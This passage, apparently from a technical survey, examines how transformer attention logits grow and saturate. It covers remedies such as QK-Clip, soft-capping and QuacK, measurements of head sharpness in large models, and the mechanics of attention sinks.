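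Sharp attention and instability occur together, but this doesn't establish that sharp attention causes the instability. A head that has correctly learned to select one token also has low entropy. Zhai and colleagues' remedy, $\sigma$Reparam, writes each weight matrix as a learned number times a matrix whose largest singular value is 1. The learned number can still grow, so $\sigma$Reparam doesn't put a hard limit on the logits either.

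Muon revived interest in logit limits. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a trillion-parameter language model, describes a 53-billion-parameter test model trained with plain Muon, in which the largest attention logit quickly passed 1,000. The team writes that logits of this size usually lead to loss spikes and sometimes to divergence, and that the problem is more common with Muon than with AdamW. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) recorded an attention score of 27,264 in GPT-2 small, a far smaller model, after 86,000 steps with Muon and no weight decay.

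Muon doesn't always have this effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, found stable logits in a 160-million-parameter model. The model's attention includes RMS normalization, which may be why the logits were stable.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and a very large logit doesn't necessarily mean a very large difference. As Henry and colleagues note, logits of 760, 752 and 750 give exactly the same probabilities as 12, 4 and 2. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a maximum logit of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a working chat model. The largest logits were in attention-sink heads and came from constant terms that the model adds to its queries and keys. Fine-tuning with Muon or AdamW changed the maximum by no more than 1%,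 so very large logits don't always keep growing or ruin a model.

### QK-Clip

Kimi Team's solution, QK-Clip, rescales the weights of any head whose logits get too large. After every optimizer step, it does the following for each head:

1. It takes the largest logit $S_{\max}$ that the head produced for any pair of tokens in the current batch. The forward pass has already computed this number.
2. If $S_{\max}$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, it computes $\gamma = \tau/S_{\max}$.
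3. It multiplies the head's query and key matrices by $\sqrt\gamma$ each, which multiplies all of the head's logits by $\gamma$.

For instance, a head with a largest logit of 400 and a threshold of 100 has $\gamma = 0.25$, so both matrices shrink by half. The product $W$ shrinks to a quarter of its size but keeps its direction, and the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

Kimi K2 used a clipping threshold of 100. Its largest logit rose quickly to 100, stayed there under the clipping, and fell into a lower, stable range after about 30% of training. In the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads triggered the clip at least once, and none did after that. The divergence theorems don't predict this decline, but they leave out weight decay, which K2 used. The decline was only in the model's largest logit, so it doesn't show that the gaps between logits in a typical head shrank.

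QK-Clip's threshold of 100 is far too high to prevent attention from selecting a single token. If one token has a logit of 100 and 1,000 others have logits of zero, the others together receive about $4\times10^{-41}$ of the attention. QK-Clip also sets no lower limit, so negative competing logits can make the gap even larger. In a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, Kimi Team lowered the threshold to 30 and saw a negligible effect on the loss. Even a gap of 30 is more than twice the gap needed to put 99% of attention on one of 1,000 tokens.

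Motif Technologies (2026), in *Motif 3*, trained a 314-billion-parameter model with QK-Clip, checking the logits every 10 steps. The threshold was 100 in the main phase of training and 200 in a later phase with 256,000-token contexts. Selecting a single token wouldn't have required the higher threshold, because even at that length a token gets 99% of the attention if its logit is about 17 above all the others.

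In this model, several query heads share each key projection. Splitting the reduction equally shrank the shared keys faster than training could restore them, and in preliminary runs the key weights degenerated toward zero. Motif Technologies explains this by the gradients from the different query heads, which partly cancel. With $G$ query heads per key head, they therefore multiply the keys by $\gamma^r$ and the queries by $\gamma^{1-r}$, where

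$$r = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt G}.$$

Motif 3 has 80 query heads and 16 key heads, so $G = 5$ and $r$ is about 0.31. Halving the logits multiplies the keys by 0.81 and the queries by 0.62, whereas an equal split would multiply both by 0.71.

Clipping can also change the direction of $W$ when several heads share a key projection, because it scales the projection according to the head that needs the strongest reduction. This can shrink the content logits of another head that never crossed the threshold. Clipping leaves the separate key for that head's position-dependent logits unchanged, so the balance between content and position shifts, which may change the ranking of the tokens.

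QK-Clip may not keep training stable at high learning rates. When Han, Zhao and colleagues raised the learning rate to ten times their usual value, the run with QK-Clip diverged at step 884, while the run with query-key normalization stayed stable. In *Musec* (2026), Muon diverged at the highest learning rate both with and without QK-Clip, but a method that limits the singular values of the momentum converged. QK-Clip corrects the weights only after a step, so one large step can do damage before the correction.

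Kimi Team chose clipping partly because K2 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which saves memory by storing a compressed vector for each past token instead of its full keys. They thought query-key normalization couldn't be used with MLA because it seemed to need those keys. Han, Zhao and colleagues showed that it can be used if the model stores one extra number per token for each group of heads, which reduces generation speed by less than 2%. Their normalized model also had a lower training loss than the clipped one and averaged 46.3 on downstream tests, against 44.8. They tested only models of 400 million parameters, so the advantage may not carry over to much larger ones.

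### Soft-capping

Soft-capping changes the logits themselves and leaves the weights alone. It usually replaces each logit $z$ with

$$c\,\tanh(z/c),$$

which is close to $z$ for small logits and never goes beyond $\pm c$. Kimi Team rejected it because the underlying dot products can still grow too large before the cap applies.

The largest possible gap between two capped logits is $2c$, so a cap of 50 allows gaps of up to 100, enough for practically complete saturation. But with a cap, increasing $W$ doesn't always sharpen attention. For example, if two tokens have raw logits of 20 and 10, a cap of 50 changes them to 19.0 and 9.9, and the first token gets 99.99% of the attention. Multiplying $W$ by ten raises the raw logits to 200 and 100, but the capped logits are 50.0 and 48.2, and the first token's share drops to 85%. As $W$ grows further, both shares approach 50%.

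Increasing the norm still helps if the selected token's logit is positive and all the others are negative, because the capped logits then move toward opposite limits. If some $W$ gives all the logits the right signs, the argument behind Theorem 1 suggests that the lowest-loss matrices of large norm should keep every logit as far from zero as possible, rather than having the largest gaps for their norm.

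### Learning rates and orthogonality constraints

Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, limit how much the logits change per step instead of how large they can get. A change in $W_Q$ affects the logits more when $W_K$ is large, and vice versa. Their method, QuacK, therefore makes each matrix's learning rate inversely proportional to the norm of the other matrix.

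A model with two equal factors shows how QuacK slows the growth of the logit gap. Let the gap be $w = a^2$, and suppose the optimizer takes full-size steps in a consistent direction. With a fixed learning rate, $a$ grows linearly, so the gap grows like $t^2$. With a learning rate proportional to $1/a$, the gap grows only linearly. QuacK therefore delays saturation but does not rule it out.

Anson and Aitchison trained models with about a billion parameters for 5,000 steps with Muon. At the lowest of three learning rates, all the methods performed similarly. QuacK remained stable at the highest rate, where QK-Clip was unstable. With ordinary attention, query-key normalization did slightly better than QuacK. With MLA, QuacK outperformed QK-Clip. The runs were too short to show whether QuacK's logits would eventually level off.

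Yoshihara trained GPT-2 small with attention matrices constrained to have orthonormal columns, which fixes all their singular values at 1. If token vectors have length at most $R$, the logits stay between $-R^2/\sqrt d$ and $R^2/\sqrt d$. Yoshihara proves that this bound keeps the softmax Jacobian from shrinking below a positive constant.

However, that constant can be extremely small. GPT-2 small has token vectors with 768 entries and heads of size 64. With unit gains in the layer normalization, $R^2$ is 768, so a logit can be as large as $768/\sqrt{64} = 96$. A typical logit for random tokens is only about 1. Under this constraint, attention therefore starts out diffuse, but logits can still grow large enough to concentrate it almost entirely on one token.

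Training was unstable in both configurations that kept the columns of the attention matrices perpendicular but let their lengths vary. The largest singular values of these matrices grew explosively. With the strict constraint on attention, training was stable, and the validation loss was 3.37 or 3.35, depending on the constraint in the feedforward layers, compared with 3.39 without constraints. These are single runs with shared settings, and the loosely constrained matrices had no weight decay. Yoshihara didn't measure logits or entropy during training, so saturation is a plausible but undemonstrated cause of the instability.

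### Which premises of the theorems remain

The theorems on divergence assume that the logits are proportional to $W$, that nothing limits its size, and that training follows the optimizer's updates without later corrections. Each method interferes with these premises differently:

| Method | Can logit gaps grow without limit? | Premise it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization of inputs | Yes | None |
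| Query-key normalization, fixed scale | No, at most $2g$ | Logits proportional to $W$ |
| Query-key normalization, learned scale or gains | Yes, through the scale or gains | Logits proportional to $W$ |
| Soft-capping | No, at most $2c$ | Logits proportional to $W$ |
| QK-Clip | Not in practice, because clipping shrinks $W$ | Uncorrected updates, unlimited $W$ |
| QuacK | Yes, but more slowly | A learning rate that doesn't depend on the weights |
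| Orthogonality constraint | No, for inputs of bounded length | Unlimited $W$ |

A fixed limit on the gaps contradicts both the premises and the conclusion of these theorems. In one of the proofs by Wu and colleagues, the excess loss falls at least as fast as one over the cumulative step size, which forces the correct token's attention probability toward 1. With a fixed scale $g$, that probability can't exceed the ceiling, so the loss can't reach the same minimum. The difference may be negligible in practice if the ceiling is 0.9999999.

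Clipping disrupts the direction of $W$ more easily than it disrupts the selection of a single token. QK-Clip keeps $W$ at a finite size, where the best direction still depends on the token scores and the loss function. A clipped head can still put nearly all its attention on one token when the direction of $W$ differs from the max-margin direction.

None of the directional convergence theorems covered so far includes query-key normalization, and Han, Zhao and colleagues state that they don't offer a theory of how it affects optimization. If the scale is fixed, finite matrices can usually reach the lowest loss, so we have no reason to expect a max-margin limit. If the scale can grow, the argument behind Theorem 1 suggests that the lowest-loss matrices should get closer to maximizing the smallest difference in cosine between the selected key and its competitors. This maximization problem isn't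 convex in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and can have several local solutions. A proof would have to show that gradient descent converges to one of them and that the learned scale keeps growing as it does.

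## Measurements on large trained models

A head's margin problem keeps changing during ordinary training, so researchers studying large models have instead measured the effects we would expect from the theorems: growing norms, directions that settle, large logits and attention probabilities close to 1. All of these can also have other causes.

### Norm growth in T5

In an early measurement from 2020, Merrill and colleagues computed the norm of the encoder parameters at 104 checkpoints from the pretraining of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. The norm grew almost exactly in proportion to $\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps, and it grew faster in later layers. The cosine between the parameters at consecutive checkpoints quickly approached 1, which they took as a sign that the direction of the parameters was converging.

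They also proved that if every parameter grew without limit at the same rate, the network would approach a "saturated" version of itself, in which softmax attention goes entirely to the tokens with the highest logit.

A random walk would produce the same measurements, however. Suppose the parameters start near zero, and each interval between checkpoints adds a step of fixed length that is perpendicular to all the earlier steps, as random steps in a high-dimensional space nearly are. As with the perpendicular steps under query-key normalization, the norm then grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$. The cosine between checkpoint $n$ and the next one is

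$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+1}},$$

which is 0.953 at $n = 10$ and 0.995 at $n = 100$. It approaches 1 even though the direction never settles, since checkpoints $n$ and $2n$ are always 45 degrees apart. Nearly parallel neighbors only show that the steps are short compared with the parameters. Comparing checkpoints at $t$ and $2t$ would be a better test.

The updates also look more like drift than steady growth along a max-margin direction. Merrill and colleagues found that the cosine between the update and the current parameters rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell toward zero. Steady growth along a max-margin direction would keep it close to 1. They calculated that under T5's learning-rate schedule, the parameter norm grows as $\sqrt t$ if updates are perpendicular to the parameters, but could grow as fast as about $e^{\sqrt t}$ if they are aligned.

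Such noisy updates could still contain a weak but steady component, particularly in a single head. As in their weight-decay runs, the norm covers far more than the key-query matrices, so it couldn't show whether such a component exists.

### Multiplying every parameter by 1,000

Merrill and colleagues tested how saturated a trained network is by comparing it with a copy whose parameters were all 1,000 times as large. In a fully saturated network, this scaling would not change the direction of the representations. They ran 100 sentences through both versions and averaged the cosine similarity between their representations.

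| Model | Cosine with the scaled copy, final layer |
|---|---|
| Small language models (38 million parameters) | 1.00 |
| T5-base, XLNet | at least 0.9 |
| RoBERTa | 0.65 (0.94 one layer earlier) |
| BERT | lower than RoBERTa |
| Untrained models | about 0, except T5 |

Training clearly moves these networks toward their saturated versions. But a high cosine says little about whether attention selects one token. Take a head that gives its top token probability $p$ and divides the rest evenly among $T-1$ others. If all the value vectors have the same length and point in unrelated directions, the cosine between the head's output and the top token's value vector is about

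$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2/(T-1)}}.$$

With 1,000 tokens and $p = 0.1$, the cosine is 0.96. The other 999 value vectors mostly cancel out, so the output points in almost the same direction as the saturated output, even though 90% of the attention is on other tokens. The test also scales the feedforward layers and everything else in the network, so a low cosine could come from those parts rather than from attention.

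Merrill and colleagues then counted how many positions each head attended to in the small models trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text. The heads split into two groups, one attending to about one position and the other to about 41, roughly the average number of positions a query can see in an 83-token input. The researchers describe the first group as picking a maximum and the second as computing an average. The better of the two model types also had a few heads in between.

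This split is less informative than it looks because it comes from counting positions in the scaled copies. Multiplying both the query and key matrices by 1,000 multiplies the logits by at least a million. After that, almost any head without ties attends to a single position, even if its top token had only 5% of the attention before the scaling.

The averaging heads are more surprising, because their logits must have been equal to within about a millionth to remain tied after scaling. In the limit of infinite norm, these heads average evenly over the context, so a network can approach its saturated version without all its heads approaching the selection of a single token.

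### How sharp the heads are

More recent studies measure attention probabilities without rescaling the model. Varre and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax attention and one with unnormalized sigmoid attention, with matching hyperparameters and training compute. On random text samples from the Pile, they computed the average share of each head's total attention that went to the token with the highest logit. The softmax heads were much sparser by this measure.

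Some of this difference comes from the functions themselves. For two tokens with logits of 5 and 3, softmax gives the first 88% of the attention. A sigmoid gives them weights of 0.993 and 0.953, so the first token's share is only 51%. Softmax models do end up with more concentrated attention, but this comparison can't separate the effect of training on the logits from the effect of the function applied to them. The measure also counts attention to the opening token of a text, which is often large for reasons unrelated to that token's content.

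Entropy roughly indicates how many tokens a head attends to, since a head with entropy $H$ (in natural units) is as spread out as one that attends equally to $e^H$ tokens. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) measured the entropy of heads in a small model trained first on abstract stack operations and then on a retrieval task. Five of its eight heads had an entropy near 0.8, and the other three were near 3.0. These values correspond to about 2 and 20 tokens if they are in natural units, and even the sharper heads were some way from selecting one token.

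The useful heads had sharp attention, but when the same researchers used regularization to sharpen attention in other models, they didn't get the same benefits.

Entropy also varies across layers and heads in larger models. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) mapped it for every head and found very similar maps in two Qwen3 models of different sizes, but a different map in LLaMA 3.2 1B. The paper attributes the similarity to architecture, because the two Qwen3 models have the same number of layers and heads. Similar training data and methods could also explain it, since the two models belong to the same family.

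In *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied selection geometrically in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which has 144 heads. They fed it chapters of *War and Peace*. For each query, they took the $N$ tokens with the highest attention probabilities, multiplied each token's embedding by its probability, and summed the results. They counted a selected token as distinguishable if its scaled embedding was at least as close to this sum as the nearest scaled embedding of an unselected token.

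The distinguishable share fell as $N$ rose to about 16, then leveled off at 70–85%. In a separate test, the distances became statistically indistinguishable from what the paper's formula predicts for randomly chosen tokens when $N$ reached about 6% of the context, or some 60 tokens out of 1,024.

These figures suggest that a head can usefully single out a few dozen tokens at most, but they don't show whether it selects only one. At $N = 1$ the sum is just the top token's scaled embedding, so that token counts as distinguishable whether it has 99% of the attention or 1%.

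Mudarisov and colleagues also perturbed the logits slightly and recorded how much the attention probabilities changed at different softmax temperatures. The most sensitive head followed a $1/\text{temperature}$ curve below 0.1. At temperatures of 1 and above, sensitivity was about a hundred times lower. (Their theoretical bound of $1/(4\,\text{temperature})$ is too small by a factor of two, as a tie between two tokens shows.)

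The rise in sensitivity at low temperatures implies that the most sensitive heads have nearly tied top logits for many queries. If one logit were clearly the largest, lowering the temperature would saturate the head and its sensitivity would fall to zero.

### Growth late in pretraining

Near-ties also affect how fast logits grow. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) measured the standard deviation of the logits at checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models. Late in training, it grew in some attention heads roughly as the cube root of the cumulative step size. The output layer's logits didn't grow this way. Judging by their entropy, the heads in later layers were already sharply peaked.

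Cube-root growth is much faster than the logarithmic growth in the divergence theorems. Training eight times as long doubles every logit gap under the cube-root law, while logarithmic growth would add about 2.1 to each gap.

To explain the cube root, Liu and colleagues study a model that learns to imitate a fixed teacher with a very sharp softmax. Let $\beta$ be the standard deviation of the learner's logits, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the top two logits divided by $\beta$. Once the learner has found the right direction, an input adds much to the loss only if $\beta\Delta$ is small, which means that its top two logits nearly tie. If the inputs vary continuously and the density $\rho$ of $\Delta$ isn't zero at $\Delta = 0$, the share of such inputs shrinks like $1/\beta$. With $\tau$ as the cumulative step size,

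$$L \propto \frac{\rho(0)}{\beta}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{d\tau} \propto -\frac{dL}{d\beta} \propto \frac{1}{\beta^2}, \qquad \beta \propto \tau^{1/3}.$$

The divergence theorems assume a fixed, finite data set. The smallest logit gap in such a set eventually becomes large, and the gradient then decays exponentially. When inputs vary continuously, some near-ties always remain, and they make the gradient decay more slowly. Liu and colleagues found that the density of logit gaps at zero was also nonzero in Pythia.

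If inputs can come arbitrarily close to a tie, no finite $W$ gives the right token a gap of at least 1 on every possible input, so the max-margin problem has no solution. It may still have a solution on a finite sample of those inputs, but that solution can change as training brings in new text. In Liu and colleagues' model, the learner's matrix quickly aligns with the teacher's direction, rather than a max-margin one, and afterwards mostly grows in norm.

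The model also suggests that the last inputs saturate slowly. For 1,000 tokens with independent Gaussian logits, $\Delta$ roughly follows an exponential distribution with rate $\sqrt{2\ln 1{,}000} \approx 3.7$. A token can have 90% of the attention only if its logit, after scaling by $\beta$, exceeds the runner-up's by at least 2.2. About 56% of inputs miss this threshold at $\beta = 10$, and about 8% miss it at $\beta = 100$. Under the cube-root law, reducing the share from 56% to 8% takes 1,000 times as much training.

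The match with Pythia is suggestive, but the derivation assumes gradient flow, and Pythia's developers trained with Adam. If Adam's steps did not shrink, the logits should grow faster than the cube root. The agreement would make sense if minibatch noise dominates Adam's denominator, because Adam then behaves more like plain gradient descent. A few extreme logits can also raise the standard deviation without making attention more selective among the remaining tokens.

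### What changes after pretraining

Short fine-tuning runs leave attention logits close to their pretrained values. *Muon-RT* (Das, Verma and Mishra, 2026) measured every head of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 24 prompts. Before fine-tuning, 26 to 28 heads had logits above 100. After fine-tuning, the overall maximum had barely changed, and the logits of the heads with the largest values had grown by at most 13–20%. The norms of the query and key weights changed by less than 0.05%.

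These runs used no weight decay, so decay can't have held the norms in place. The runs were just very short, at 252 steps on one task and 166 on the other. With learning rates that peaked at 0.00005 or less, their cumulative step size was at most about 0.006, compared with 15 in the earlier example of a 100,000-step run with AdamW. The results show that fine-tuned models inherit their attention logits from pretraining, but not that the logits had reached a limit.

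Heavier post-training can change how concentrated attention is. *S³* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary Qwen3 models with versions trained to reason at length before answering. It split the difference in weights into a part within the singular directions of the ordinary model's matrices and a part outside them. Adding only the outside part to the ordinary model made attention more concentrated, while adding only the inside part made it more diffuse.

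Multiplying a weight matrix by a constant changes it only within its existing directions, so the sharpening that Ma and colleagues observed came from new directions rather than simple growth of the old ones.

### Attention sinks

In language models, the most concentrated attention usually falls on an attention sink, most often the first token of the text, which carries little relevant content. Gu and colleagues measured how common sinks are, using the same 30% threshold as in their weight-decay runs. Uniform attention would give the first token about 7% on average, because early queries can attend to only a few tokens.

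| Model | Sink heads, ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The sinks persist when the text is random, so they don't depend on the text's meaning. They vanish in the LLaMA and Mistral models when the sequence is one token repeated. These models encode only relative positions, and Gu and colleagues prove that identical tokens then have identical internal vectors, which leaves nothing to distinguish the first one.

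Sinks are also common in small models, even in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, and instruction tuning hardly affects them. In Gu and colleagues' own 20,000-step pretraining runs, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Strong concentration on one token can therefore develop early in training, long before training approaches the limit in the theorems.

One explanation is that attending to the first token lets a head contribute almost nothing to the output. A head that responds to a specific feature must still distribute its attention when that feature is absent, since softmax probabilities sum to one. In LLaMA 3 8B, the first token's value vector has a much smaller norm than the others, so attention placed there adds little to the output. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two published examples. A head in Gemma 7B responds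 to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and a head in Llama 2 7B is active on computer code but dormant on Wikipedia text.

Ran-Milo proved that a task of this kind requires an attention sink. Each sequence starts with a marker token that has no content, and one later token is a trigger. At the trigger, the layer must output the average of the tokens after the marker, up to and including the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zero. In a single softmax layer, the attention from every non-trigger position to the first token must approach 1 for almost all inputs as the worst-case error goes to zero.

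The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the layer leaves a fixed amount of attention on content tokens at some non-trigger position. Its output there has to be nearly zero, so the value matrix must shrink those tokens' vectors to almost nothing. But then two sequences that differ only in such a token would get nearly the same output at the trigger, although their correct averages differ. The layer therefore has to keep the content vectors intact and give them almost no attention at non-trigger positions, where the attention must go to the first token because no other tokens are left.

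The result doesn't depend on how training reaches the low error. It is closely related to the divergence theorems, because the first token is in effect the optimal token at every non-trigger position, and no finite logit gap makes the error exactly zero. Ran-Milo trained models on 16-token sequences until every error in a batch was below 0.01. If the value matrix passes content through unchanged, that requires about 99% of the attention to be on the first token before the trigger, which corresponds to a logit gap of about 7.2 over 14 competing tokens with equal logits.

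With several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. A trained model with four layers and four heads per layer did have strong sinks, but one head gave the first token almost no attention. The task also provides exactly one token without content. With several such tokens, a head could still do nothing while dividing its attention among them.

Varre and colleagues similarly object that the need for a no-op isn't a full explanation. A head could also produce a steady output by spreading its attention over many tokens, so this need doesn't explain why a single token gets nearly all the attention. They attribute the concentration to an optimization bias in their model, where feedback between value vectors and logits favors whichever token starts ahead.

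Both explanations involve normalization, and removing it removes the sinks. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters with unnormalized sigmoid attention. Ran-Milo proved that ReLU attention can solve the trigger task with no attention on the first token, and the trained ReLU models had no sinks. *Softpick* (2025) also reports no sinks after replacing softmax with a rectified version that can give tokens exactly zero attention.

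Attention may concentrate on the first token because of the optimization bias or because heads need a way to output almost nothing, and a model that keeps softmax helps to separate these explanations. In the baseline model of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers and 83% in layer 21. Adding a learned gate, which can shrink a head's output directly, reduced the figure for layer 21 to 4%. The gated model kept softmax normalization and the joint training of values and logits that drives the optimization bias, but its heads had another way to output almost nothing.

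I would expect a pure optimization bias to persist after this change, so the result favors the explanation that sinks arise from the need for a no-op. The evidence isn't decisive, because the gate also changes the gradients that reach the logits. Both explanations could also be true, with the need for a no-op leading heads to use a sink and the feedback between values and logits helping determine which token becomes the sink.

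### Reading a saturated head as a rule

A head that gives the first token 95% of its attention meets any reasonable threshold for token selection, but it usually isn't copying information from that token. A token's contribution to the output depends on its value vector as well as its attention probability. Suppose the first token has 83% of the attention and a value vector of length 0.05, while the other value vectors have length 1. The first token's contribution has size $0.83 \times 0.05 \approx 0.04$. If a single other token has the remaining 17%, its contribution has size 0.17, about four times as much.

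Such a head's function may be visible only in the rare cases when it attends to something other than the sink. A rule for the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B must therefore include both the default, attending to the sink, and the trigger that changes it. Averaging the attention over all queries would hide the trigger, and so would testing the rule on text that contains few apostrophes.

Sinks also distort the statistics that seem to support the theorems. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the very large logits belong to sink heads and come from constant terms, not from the key-query matrix $W$. These heads are the closest in the model to the theorems' limit by logit size, but they provide the least evidence of which content the model treats as relevant.

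A fairer measurement would exclude the sink token, rescale the remaining attention probabilities to sum to one, and take the largest. The logit gap should be measured between the two content tokens with the highest logits, because a head can have a very large gap between the sink and every other token while its content tokens are nearly tied.
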